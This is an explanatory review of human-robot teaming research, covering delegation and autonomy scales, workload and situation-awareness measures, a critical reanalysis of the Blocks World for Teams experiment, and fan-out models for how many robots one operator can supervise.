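# Workload, opacity and performance when people delegate tasks to autonomous agents in human-robot teams

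## What does a person hand over to a robot teammate, and what can it cost?

A human-robot team is a group of people and machines that work on a shared task, with the machines making some of the decisions. Drone crews, disaster-response squads and the engineers who run planetary rovers all work in such teams. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have long asked how many of the decisions a machine should make, as have researchers in the younger field of human-robot interaction. They use *agent* for a robot, or the software controlling one, that carries out tasks and makes some decisions itself. *Delegation* means giving an agent a task and some authority to decide how to do it. People usually delegate to save themselves work, but they may lose track of what the agent is doing, and the team may perform worse.

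Suppose a technician and a wheeled robot are collecting parts from a building's storerooms and laying them on a bench in assembly order. They can't see each other when they are in different rooms. If the robot accepts only orders like "go to that room" and "pick up that part", the technician has to issue a new one every minute or so, but always knows where the robot is. If it also accepts "find the part", the robot chooses which rooms to search, and the technician knows which part it is looking for but hears nothing until it reports success. With "finish the job", one order covers the whole afternoon. The robot also chooses which part to fetch next, so the technician may walk to the far storeroom for a gearbox that the robot is already carrying to the bench. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, built a similar series of commands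 into a simulated block-fetching game and measured how each increase in the robot's autonomy affected the players.

Even a simple errand, such as fetching a can of soda, requires a lot of a robot. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) lists the skills (planning a path, avoiding obstacles, opening the refrigerator, grasping the can), knowledge (where the refrigerator is, where the robot itself is, what the right can looks like) and resources (such as battery charge and time) involved, and calls the total *capacity*. An agent that lacks any part of it depends on someone else for that part. For example, a parts robot that grips well but confuses two similar brackets still needs the technician to tell them apart.

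### Ability and permission

The word "autonomy" covers two things that a robot can have separately. *Self-sufficiency* is what it can do unaided, and *self-directedness* is what it may decide without outside control. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates self-sufficiency with the Roomba, which vacuums a room without help, and self-directedness with the Mars rover, which had little of it because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (the paper that predates the 2014 one with the same main title), traces the distinction to Bradshaw's "descriptive" and "prescriptive" dimensions of autonomy and to Castelfranchi's contrast between independence and autonomy of delegation.

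Both properties hold only relative to a task. Johnson and colleagues point out that a car in the Urban Challenge, a driverless race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, could be fully autonomous on the course and still be far from able to go to the store and get groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is narrow enough. Readers therefore learn little from a *level of autonomy*, meaning how many of a task's decisions and actions the agent handles without the human, unless the experimenter also says what the task was.

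In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) consider how much an agent can do and how much it is allowed to decide, and identify a typical problem for each combination. An agent that can do little and may decide little is a burden, because the technician has to steer it from room to room and might be quicker alone. A capable agent that may decide little is under-used (they write "under-reliance"). Their example is the early Mars rovers. Because a mistake could have been so expensive, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers, and their capabilities went partly unused. Over-trust occurs when an agent has more freedom than competence, as would happen if the robot that confuses brackets were left to fill the bench by itself.

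The remaining corner is *opacity*, where the agent is able and has the freedom to use its ability, but its teammates cannot tell what it is doing or will do next. Matching permission to ability more closely does not solve this problem. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the designer's main challenge as moving up the diagonal, raising ability and permission together. That path leads away from burden and avoids under-use and over-trust, but it ends in opacity unless the designer also addresses communication.

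### Scales of delegation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a work on remotely operated undersea machines, sets out the best-known scale of autonomy. The scale has ten levels, which later authors usually reproduce in condensed form. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. It carries out that suggestion at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for the human. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

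The steps from 7 to 9 change what the human finds out but hardly change what the computer does. Moving an agent up these steps makes it more opaque by definition, so finding that people then know less about it would not be a discovery. As Johnson and colleagues note, Sheridan and Verplank originally described their table, in its title, as covering "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing which room to search next, and later researchers applied it to whole missions. This is one of several criticisms of level scales.

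*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) splits the single scale into three dimensions, using the example of a subordinate who books travel. *Abstraction* is how broad the task is. "Get me to LAX on Monday" leaves more to the subordinate than an order that names the booking site, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. *Authority* is how far the subordinate can act without checking back. *Aggregation* is how many resources the subordinate controls, such as whether they can make $5,000 decisions alone or must refer anything over $100 to the supervisor. For the parts robot, resources might mean the lift, a second cart or the remaining battery charge. An increase in any of the three dimensions counts as more automation. Authority applies separately to tasks and to resources, so a full description of a delegation needs four settings.

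Miller also proposes seven grades of authority, from full to none:

| Grade | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Decides and acts, with no duty to report |
| Inform | Decides and acts, then reports; the human cannot override |
| Override | Acts and reports; the human can step in and change the plan |
| Approval | Makes a plan, and acts only after the human accepts it |
| Recommend | Proposes a plan; the human decides and chooses who carries it out |
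| Monitor | Watches the human plan and act, and offers criticism |
| None | Nothing; the human has not delegated the task |

A supervisor can grant different levels of authority within one job. In Miller's example of a drone photographing a target, the automation might need approval to launch the drone, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the pictures. The right to override gives the human less control than it appears to, because they may step in too late or destabilise the system by stepping in. Miller also argues that delegation brings no benefit unless the supervisor hands over some authority. If a technician says "finish the job" but insists on approving every trip, the approvals add back much of the work that the more abstract order saved.

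### Measuring burden, opacity and performance

*Management burden* is the work of instructing, monitoring and correcting an agent. *Workload* is the total demand on a person, including management burden and the person's own share of the task. The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. According to NASA, the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. In the full version, people also judge which of the six contributed most to their workload, which takes extra time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) concludes that the full version gives more insight while placing a reasonable burden on participants.

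NASA calls the index a gold standard, but it scores 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing a scale, according to *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for robot research. The checklist covers how the questionnaire was developed, and a questionnaire that scores poorly on it may still measure workload well. The bigger difficulty here is that the index covers a person's whole workload, including tasks that don't involve the robot. A technician who no longer steers the robot may use the spare time to fetch more parts alone, and so report the same workload as before even though managing the robot takes less effort.

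For that reason, experimenters also ask people how demanding the agent itself was to work with, or count the commands they gave it. Others estimate *neglect time*, how long an agent stays productive without human attention. Counting commands is objective, but the count falls almost automatically as orders become more abstract, and it leaves out any time the technician spends wondering where the robot has gone.

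Opacity is harder to measure. Johnson and colleagues define it as team members' inability to stay aware enough of one another's state and actions to keep the team working effectively. Its counterpart is *transparency*, the information that an agent or its interface gives about its actions, reasons, plans or uncertainty. Because opacity is a difficulty that people have with an agent, researchers mostly study it by testing people's *situation awareness*: whether they perceive what is happening, understand it and can anticipate what comes next. The easiest way is to have participants rate or rank their own awareness. However, people don't know what they have missed, and knowing how well the team did can influence their answers.

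The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what participants know about a situation instead of relying on self-assessment. The experimenter freezes a simulation at random times, asks the participant which room the robot is in, what it is carrying and where it will go next, and checks the answers against the simulation. According to the reference entry *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, the freezes avoid the forgetting and after-the-fact reconstruction that make later interviews unreliable. In two studies, Endsley, the engineer behind the method, found that interrupting people mid-task did not intrude on their normal behaviour and that limits of memory did not undermine their answers. The method still needs a task that can stop, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a real robot climbing a staircase.

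*Team performance* is the joint result of humans and agents, typically measured by completion time, errors and the number of targets found. A team can do well on one measure and badly on another, such as when it empties the storerooms quickly but lays the parts out in the wrong order. The time needed to search rooms also varies so much that a difference in average time may be mostly luck. Errors can be more informative when they reveal a cause. For example, if the technician and the robot both bring the same gearbox, one of them did not know what the other was doing.

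### The trade-off as a hypothesis

Before running their experiment, Johnson and colleagues predicted that as an agent's autonomy rose, the burden of managing it would fall and its opacity would grow. They expected team performance to depend on both, improving at first and then declining, so that the most autonomous agent would not produce the best-performing team.

They expected this to happen when designers give no support for managing *interdependence*, the ways in which one teammate's work depends on, or could be helped by, another's. Some dependencies are hard, as when the robot cannot deliver a part from a locked room until the technician opens it. Others are soft, as when a remark that the third storeroom is empty saves a teammate a trip but isn't strictly needed. Johnson and colleagues' earlier *Coactive Design* paper reports a small pilot in which all-human teams did a similar fetching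 task. Progress updates and news about where things were made up roughly 60% of the teams' communication. A robot that reports only "done" leaves out nearly all of that information.

If the effort saved by each step up in autonomy always outweighed the added confusion, "finish the job" would be the best order to give. Even with workload falling and opacity rising, performance peaks at a middle level of autonomy only if the savings shrink, or the confusion does more harm, as autonomy rises. Both are plausible. Cutting sixty orders to ten spares the technician fifty, while cutting ten to one spares only nine more. And not knowing which room the robot is in matters little until the robot is also choosing which part to fetch. But on a job where the technician and the robot never get in each other's way, opacity might do no harm, and the hypothesis would fail there.

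Alonso and de la Puente (2018) describe a similar pattern in their literature review, *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*. High autonomy goes with low situation awareness, low transparency, low engagement and a higher risk of over-trust. With low autonomy, people know how the work is going but carry a heavier mental load. Alonso and de la Puente are summarizing separate works, and they write cautiously that a highly autonomous system "might" have low transparency. They leave open how sharply these effects change with the level of autonomy.

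The reasoning behind the hypothesis comes largely from aircraft cockpits. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it could correct no further, and the plane then rolled into a dive of 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blames the autopilot's lack of feedback, not too much automation. He imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead, which from the captain's point of view is also a kind of automation. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and somebody would have looked into it.

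Norman supports this with a 1979 accident that involved no automation. A commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated at the controls. The captain rarely answered callouts anyway, so the first officer did not take the silence as a warning. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during approaches in a simulator, a quarter of the flights crashed. Silence from a human partner was dangerous too, not just silence from a machine. If Norman is right, opacity is a design fault that usually accompanies autonomy, and a better design could flatten the curve. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this well. In the 747, the autopilot physically turned the control wheel, so the information was technically available, but no one noticed it.

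In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on pilot surveys, simulator studies and incident reports to describe *automation surprises*, which occur when the system does not do what the crew expected. Crews typically asked, "What is it doing now?" They usually noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then there might be little time to recover. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediately preceding order, its users did not fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback. A robot told to "finish the job" is designed to act without an order for each step. How well its users understand it and how much feedback they get depend on training and the interface.

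Woods and Sarter also raise a difficulty for the burden half of the hypothesis, although airliners differ from parts robots and their crews train for far longer than most experimental participants. A team needs more monitoring and communication as trouble grows, so the work of dealing with an automated partner tends to increase when people have the least attention to spare. A technician who gives a robot one order all afternoon may spend ten frantic minutes finding out what it has done, and neither a command count nor workload averaged over the afternoon would show much of that.

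## What did the Blocks World experiment find when it measured all three costs?

Johnson and colleagues tested their prediction with a computer game in which one person and one software agent fetch coloured blocks. The 2012 experiment involved only 24 people and used a scripted agent far simpler than those of 2026. The experiment's strength is that they measured management burden, opacity and team performance together while the same people did the same task at four levels of autonomy.

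### The game

Blocks World for Teams adapts Blocks World, a classic artificial intelligence problem in which a program plans how to stack blocks in a given order. In the team version, the blocks are scattered at random across nine rooms, and the players bring blocks of certain colours to a drop zone in a fixed sequence. Each player moves an avatar around a floor plan. Players can't see each other, and they can see only the blocks in their current room.

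In *RT4T*, a 2015 paper about a successor to the game, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues explain why they hid so much from the players. Teammates often coordinate by watching their surroundings and picking up non-verbal cues, which are hard for a researcher to detect and measure. Players who see nothing of each other have to coordinate through messages, and the experimenter decides which messages the game allows. The experimenter can also make players more dependent on each other by setting a more complex colour sequence.

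Even so, a player could probably finish the basic game alone, though less efficiently, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a review of software for studying such teams. The interdependence is therefore mostly soft, meaning that poor coordination between the human and the agent wastes time but doesn't stop them from finishing. This limits how much harm opacity can do in the game. The penalty might have been larger in a job where each player needed the other to proceed.

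### A faultless agent that reports almost nothing

Johnson and colleagues wanted to study burden and opacity, so they designed the experiment to exclude under-use and over-trust. To exclude over-trust, they programmed the agent never to make a mistake. It carried out every task efficiently and kept a complete record of where it had been and what it had found. To exclude under-use, they gave participants only the highest-level commands available in each condition, so nobody could steer a capable agent step by step. When the agent chose its own rooms, it went to the nearest one it had not yet searched. Most human players had done the same, and the researchers thought participants would find this easy to understand and predict.

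The agent told participants only when it had finished a task, not which rooms were empty, what it was carrying or where it was going next. All-human teams in Johnson and colleagues' earlier pilot had talked about such things constantly. Johnson and colleagues deliberately withheld this information. They concede that doing so might seem extreme in a game where the need to coordinate is so obvious, but argue that similarly opaque systems are common in practice.

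### Which decisions changed hands

The two main decisions in the game are whether to look for a block or deliver one, which includes choosing the colour, and then which room to search. The rest is routine action, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The four conditions, which Johnson and colleagues call treatments, gave the agent progressively more of this work.

| Treatment | Commands the human could give | Left to the human | Left to the agent |
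|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions: go to a room, enter it, go to a block, pick it up, put it down | All decisions, and the start of every action | Carrying out one action at a time |
| 2 | Combined actions: go to and enter a room, deliver a colour | All decisions | Carrying out several actions in a row |
| 3 | Find a colour, deliver a colour | Whether to look or deliver, and which colour | Which room to search |
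| 4 | Achieve the goal | Only the agent's first order | Both decisions and every action |

Autonomy increases unevenly across the treatments. Treatments 1 and 2 divide decisions between the person and the agent in the same way, so Sheridan and Verplank's scale hardly distinguishes them. Johnson and colleagues therefore also ranked the treatments by neglect time, which is longer in treatment 2 than in treatment 1 and infinite in treatment 4.

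Johnson and colleagues expected the move to treatment 2 to reduce the human's work without adding opacity. According to their 2015 account, treatment 3 then makes the team's work more opaque in two ways. The human no longer knows every decision, and the agent decides without information the human would have used. Suppose a participant has just looked into a room and found nothing useful. The agent cannot learn this, so it may search the same room a minute later. It makes no mistake given what it knows, but it wastes the team's time.

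The participants were students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, 17 men and 7 women aged 19 to 39. They practised until they could complete a simplified version of the task, then played each of the four treatments once. At the end they ranked the treatments in a survey. The performance figures came from the games.

Because everyone played every treatment, differences in skill between people don't distort the comparison, but people may improve from one game to the next. Johnson and colleagues describe a randomized design, which should spread the effect of practice across treatments but might not balance it among 24 people. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 study that also gave each participant four levels of autonomy, controlled for practice more directly by counterbalancing the order.

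### Burden, opacity and preference

Participants ranked the treatments from 1 to 4 by how demanding the agent was to work with, and the burden fell clearly as autonomy rose. They also ranked the treatments by how aware they had been of what the agent was doing and would do next. This awareness fell as autonomy rose, which means opacity increased. Both results matched the prediction. Participants most wanted to play again with the agent in treatment 3.

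Johnson and colleagues analysed these answers with the Friedman test, which checks whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance. If the treatments made no difference, each would get an average rank of about 2.5. The test's chi-square statistic grows as the averages move away from 2.5, and with four treatments a value above 7.815 is significant at the 5% level. All three rankings had values well above that.

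Significance alone does not show how strong a pattern is, because it also depends on the number of participants. Tomczak and Tomczak (2014), in *The need to report effect size estimates revisited*, recommend adding an effect size, which for the Friedman test is Kendall's W:

W = χ² / (n(k − 1))

n is the number of participants and k the number of treatments, so W is the chi-square divided by 24 × 3 = 72. The chi-square would be 72 if all 24 participants gave the same ranking, so W is 1 when agreement is perfect. Johnson and colleagues do not give W, so this report calculates the values in the table from their published statistics. The last column converts W into the average correlation between two participants' rankings, using a formula from *Two effect sizes*, a help page on the statistics wiki of the CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

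| What participants ranked | Chi-square | Kendall's W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of working with the agent | 34.2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Opacity (lack of awareness) | 49.7 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Preference | 22.2 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

For comparison, two rankings of four things have a correlation of 0.8 if they differ only by swapping two neighbours. Participants agreed more about which agents were hard to follow than about which were hard work, and they agreed least about which one they liked.

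A high W means that participants agreed on the order of the treatments, but the differences between treatments could still be small. If every participant had found each agent only slightly harder to follow than the one before, W for opacity would still have been 1. The rankings therefore can't be used to weigh the burden saved against the opacity added, which someone choosing a level of autonomy would want to do.

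The opacity result also concerns how aware people felt. They gave their rankings after playing all four treatments, when they knew which games had gone badly. Some participants may have known more than they thought, or less. The experimenters could have tested awareness with SAGAT instead, since a computer game is easy to pause.

Johnson and colleagues also measured burden by counting the commands participants gave, and this number fell along with the rankings. They call this count an independent measure, but treatment 4 requires only one command however the game goes. The rankings are better evidence because participants could still have found it tiring to keep track of an agent that needed no orders.

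*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a January 2026 study, found a similar result for burden. Participants reported much lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire when the robot was fully automatic than when they controlled it manually or shared control. But the difference between manual and shared control was not significant, so workload in that study did not fall steadily with each increase in autonomy.

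### Treatment 3 was the favourite

When Johnson and colleagues asked the 24 participants which team had performed best, 15 (63%) chose treatment 3, only 4 (17%) chose treatment 4, and the other 5 chose treatment 1 or 2. If all 24 had picked at random, the chance of 15 or more choosing the same treatment would have been less than one in a thousand.

Some of their reasons fit the idea that opacity was the problem. They described the treatment 3 agent as "predictable", and said that it shared information and that they could anticipate what it would do. Other reasons are more puzzling. Some participants cited low burden, though the treatment 4 agent needed fewer commands and the group had ranked it as less demanding. Johnson and colleagues infer that giving orders may not be the only kind of burden. The effort of working out what a silent partner is doing is an obvious candidate, but the survey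 did not ask about it. Some participants also called the treatment 3 agent the cleverest, although the treatment 4 agent could do more by itself.

One participant's reason was "automatic, but still have control". This describes *directability*, the human's ability to redirect an agent while it works. People could value this even if they always knew what the agent was doing. Johnson and colleagues suspect that people liked treatment 3 because it left them with the overall plan and the most room for creativity. The participants were also playing a game, and may simply have disliked that their partner made half the decisions without them in treatment 4. A technician with a shift to finish might be happier to give up the planning.

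### The peak in speed was not reliable

As predicted, teams on average finished faster as autonomy increased, then slower again at full autonomy. However, the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). If all four treatments were equally fast, differences at least this large would appear in about one experiment in five.

Johnson and colleagues blame the variation between games. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, whereas a typical coordination error, such as both players working on the same block, added about 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation of a single game and each game is independent, the average difference between two treatments has a standard error of about 46 seconds with 24 participants, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a true difference of 30 seconds. To have an 80% chance, the experimenters would have needed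 roughly 450 participants, or far more games from each one. The result is therefore only weak evidence for or against a peak.

Johnson and colleagues also point out that for 83% of participants (20 of 24), the most autonomous agent did not produce the fastest time. This is weak support for their view because the figure is close to what chance would produce. Each participant played four treatments, so if autonomy had no effect on speed, the most autonomous treatment would be expected not to be the fastest for 75% of participants, or 18 of 24. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

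In 2012, Johnson and colleagues concluded only that increasing autonomy does not always improve the performance of the whole team. By 2015, they were saying that the same experiment showed performance improving with autonomy up to a point and then declining, and that this turning point appeared in completion times, errors and user rankings. The completion times do not support that claim. The preference for treatment 3 was statistically reliable, but it does not measure how well the team did.

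Most participants thought treatment 3 performed best, although there was no reliable difference in the times. They may have been judging how smoothly the game went, since an agent standing in a doorway is easier to notice than an extra thirty seconds in a ten-minute game.

The agent spent much less time waiting for orders as its autonomy increased, but the teams were not reliably faster and entered about the same number of rooms. The agent's idle time alone would therefore be a misleading measure of the team's efficiency. The human players' idle time fell only slightly. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the interface was quick to use, or that people gave orders while their own avatar was walking. Either would mean that the early treatments required effort from participants without adding much time to the team's work, so greater autonomy had less time to save.

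### The errors

Johnson and colleagues counted three kinds of coordination problem, and all three were most common in treatment 4. They report no significance tests for these counts, so the evidence is descriptive.

The first measure was the time both players spent holding blocks of the same colour. No colour appeared twice in the sequence, so one of the two blocks was always useless. This duplication happened almost only in treatment 4. In the other treatments, the human told the agent which colour to fetch, so duplication would have required them to request a colour they were already carrying. Johnson and colleagues say this result is unsurprising. It does show that participants failed to avoid duplication once it became possible, but the gap between treatment 4 and the others comes largely from the rules.

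Lost blocks are a fairer comparison, since a participant could lose one in any treatment by dropping it in the corridor or putting it down in the wrong order. The agent never lost a block, so all the errors were human. Participants lost ten blocks in the experiment, with five in treatment 4, three in treatment 1 and two in the other treatments combined. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses in treatment 1 to high workload and those in treatment 4 to opacity. The explanation for treatment 4 is plausible, because a participant who does not know what the agent has just delivered can easily get the order wrong. But with only ten losses, treatment 4 would get five or more about 8% of the time even if each loss were equally likely to fall in any treatment, and a single careless player could account for several.

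The third problem was the agent blocking a doorway when the human wanted to enter. This happened far more often in treatment 4 than in any other. Johnson and colleagues admit that the measure is indirect, because waiting at a door can sometimes be the quickest option, but it may be the most informative of the three. The agent also chose its own rooms in treatment 3, so that alone cannot explain the increase. In treatment 3, however, the human knew which colour the agent was looking for and could do something else. Some of the increase may also have occurred because the agent was idle least in treatment 4 and so had more chances to get in the way.

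Together, the counts make it likely that the fully autonomous agent caused more coordination trouble. They do not show whether that trouble slowed the teams down or how much of it came from opacity.

### More than autonomy changed

The most serious difficulty is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of giving the agent more decisions from the effect of hearing from it less often. The agent reported only when it finished a task, and higher autonomy meant longer tasks. In treatment 1 the human heard from it after every small action, and in treatment 4 only after it had achieved the whole goal. The upper steps of Sheridan and Verplank's scale also combine more autonomy with less reporting.

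Johnson and colleagues would not regard this as a flaw, because their claim was about what happens when designers add autonomy and neglect interdependence, and they built an agent that fits that description. The experiment is a fair demonstration of that claim, but it does not support the broader claim that autonomy itself makes agents opaque.

Directability changed at the same time. In treatment 4, participants had no command for redirecting the agent once they had started it. Even someone who guessed correctly that it was heading for the red block could only change their own plan. Perhaps participants only needed to know more to avoid the blocked doorways and duplicated blocks, or perhaps they also needed a way to tell the agent to fetch the blue block instead. Johnson and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They concentrated on opacity to keep the experiment simple, and write that greater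 autonomy no doubt affects predictability and directability too.

The agent, in turn, had no information about what the human had seen or was carrying, so it could duplicate the human's work even if the human understood the agent perfectly. Calling the whole problem opacity leaves out this gap in the agent's information. A screen showing the agent's location and target would have helped the participant keep out of its way, but the agent would still have searched rooms that the participant had already found empty.

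A further experiment could separate these explanations by adding one version of treatment 4 in which the agent announces its next block and another in which it stays silent but accepts corrections. If the announcements alone removed most of the errors, the case that opacity caused them would be much stronger. Letting people play each version several times would also help. Participants played only one game with each treatment, and the agent's search rule was simple enough that they might have learned to predict it after a few.

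In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people searched for victims with a virtual robot in a game similar to Blocks World for Teams. The study compared a silent robot with three that communicated in different ways. In general, participants trusted a communicating robot more and understood it better than a silent one, and there was no evidence that the messages added to their workload. This suggests that silence alone can make an agent harder to understand, without any change in its autonomy. The study also compared a version of the task in which human and robot hardly depended on each other with one in which they depended on each other heavily. Greater awareness of the robot was associated with better team performance, more strongly in the version with heavy dependence. This fits the suspicion that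 Blocks World for Teams understates the harm of opacity, because cooperation there is optional.

Few later studies have closely followed the 2012 experiment in the same game. According to Verhagen and colleagues, most later studies of information sharing in Blocks World for Teams used teams of only artificial agents, and none varied how much humans and agents depended on each other. Johnson and colleagues call their work an "initial limited evaluation" of a simple task in a simulation. They expect the findings to hold more widely, but base this expectation on research into human teams and their experience with other experiments and field exercises.

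## Does more robot autonomy reduce the work of managing robots?

In Blocks World, people gave the agent fewer commands as its autonomy rose, and they found it less demanding to work with. But each person had only one agent, which never made a mistake, so managing it mostly meant giving commands. Someone in charge of several imperfect robots also has to monitor them, switch attention between them and correct their mistakes. More autonomy can reduce one of these kinds of work while adding to another.

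Suppose the technician from the storeroom example now has four robots that fetch parts. *Instructing* a robot means deciding what it should do and turning that into a command. *Monitoring* means checking whether any robot needs help. *Switching attention* to a robot takes time because the technician has to find out where it is, what it is carrying and why it has stopped. *Repairing mistakes* might mean sending a robot back to the far storeroom to exchange a bracket.

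| Work | What autonomy can remove | What autonomy can add |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Frequent small orders | Longer orders that take more thought |
| Monitoring | Watching every movement | Checking decisions that the person did not make |
| Switching attention | Frequent interruptions | More to catch up on after each gap |
| Repairing mistakes | Slips by a person steering the robot | Robot errors that people notice late or not at all |

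Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) divides the effort of dealing with a robot in a similar way. The user chooses which robot to help, works out its situation, plans what it should do and expresses the plan through the interface. Little of this effort is physical. Even in the last step, most of it goes into translating an intention, such as "go round the tree", into settings the interface accepts.

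Some researchers argue that a more capable robot can be harder to instruct. A robot that accepted descriptions of its surroundings and goal in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing those descriptions could take more time than the robot saved. People also find it harder to predict what a sophisticated robot will do, and if its abilities are unclear to them, they ignore those abilities and do the planning themselves.

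### How many robots can one person handle?

Researchers often measure how much work autonomy saves by the number of robots one person can operate, called *fan-out*. Fan-out depends on *neglect time* (NT), how long a robot stays productive without human attention, and *interaction time* (IT), how long a person then takes to get it working properly again.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it keeps making acceptable progress. In practice, people often step in sooner, because they can see that the robot is heading into a dead end or because they don't trust it. The alternative is to time the gap between instructions, but the result then depends on the user as well as the robot. Neglect time can also increase without the robot getting any better. For example, a robot that drives until it meets an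 obstacle will need attention less often if it drives more slowly.

Each robot takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of a person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a parts robot works for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5. The technician helps one robot for 30 seconds, spends the next 120 seconds helping four others, and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

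Cummings and Mitchell (2008) give the same formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Olsen and Goodrich replace interaction time with "interaction effort" because an observer can't tell whether a user is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a robot's activity time instead of its neglect time.

A person with a high fan-out can still have a heavy workload. In the example, each robot takes 20% of the technician's time, so five robots leave no time to spare. If more autonomy reduced the time each robot needs, an employer could give the same person more robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below that limit, the technician in the example could manage at most three robots.

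The formula also shows when autonomy fails to help. If a more autonomous robot works for 240 seconds and still needs 30 seconds of help, it takes up 11% of the technician's time instead of 20%. But if its more complicated orders take 60 seconds, the share is 20% again, and the technician gains only longer stretches without interruption.

The fan-out formula assumes that the robots are identical, work independently and never need help at the same moment. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) adds that it also assumes the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence and never responds to a false alarm. The assumption of independence does not hold in Blocks World. The formula would give the most autonomous agent there an infinite fan-out, but even one such agent got in the human's way.

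Interaction time must also stay the same however many robots there are, which Olsen and Goodrich think is unlikely. With more robots, the user takes longer to find the one that most needs help and has more situations to keep in mind. An interface could choose the robot automatically, but the user might then spend longer working out why it chose that one. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of catching up on each robot's situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

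Measuring fan-out is therefore safer than calculating it. Olsen and Goodrich propose adding robots until the team stops improving, or giving a user too many robots and counting how many are working at a typical moment. Both methods can underestimate how many robots the person could handle if the task runs out of work for them, as when a search has only two targets and a third robot adds nothing.

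Researchers can instead measure the burden on the user by keeping the number of robots fixed and adding a second task, such as mental arithmetic. The better people do on the second task, the less attention the robot needs. Olsen and Goodrich report an experiment by Crandall and Goodrich in which people driving a robot by remote control did many more sums when the robot handled more of the driving. The experiment had very few participants, but the difference was statistically significant. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) develops neglect tolerance as a way to work out how many other tasks or additional robots a user can handle in the time freed.

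### Robots that wait for help

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment a robot needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each parts robot waits 30 seconds for the technician, fan-out drops from five to 120/60 + 1 = 3. The robots would have to work alone for 240 seconds, twice as long as before, to bring it back to five.

A robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed the problem. Once the operator turns to the robot, they need time to recall its situation. Cummings and Mitchell count this recall time as part of interaction time, because their software could detect when someone selected a drone but not when they had understood what was wrong with it.

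Cummings and Mitchell's formula treats a robot's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable when the operator is idle and has missed a problem, but less reasonable when robots are queuing for help. If one robot waits 30 seconds while the operator helps another, the formula counts those 30 seconds twice, as interaction time for one robot and waiting time for the other. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control, not an exact prediction.

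Waiting time also depends on how many robots the person is managing. In *Modeling Workload Impact*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer when their operators were busier, and their simulation matched the data better once it included this effect. A waiting time measured with four drones might therefore overestimate the wait with two and underestimate it with eight. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a model that predicts in real time when a supervisor is about to fail.

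Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulated attack on air defences. Each of 12 participants supervised four drones that flew themselves, and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. The drones flew the same way for everyone, but each group of three participants got a different level of help with scheduling and weapons. One group had a table of times, another had a timeline, and a third had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods and suggested changes. For the fourth group, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

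People using the two more automated versions took less time to deal with each problem, as expected. But problems that nobody had noticed accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Typically, a participant forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger zone.

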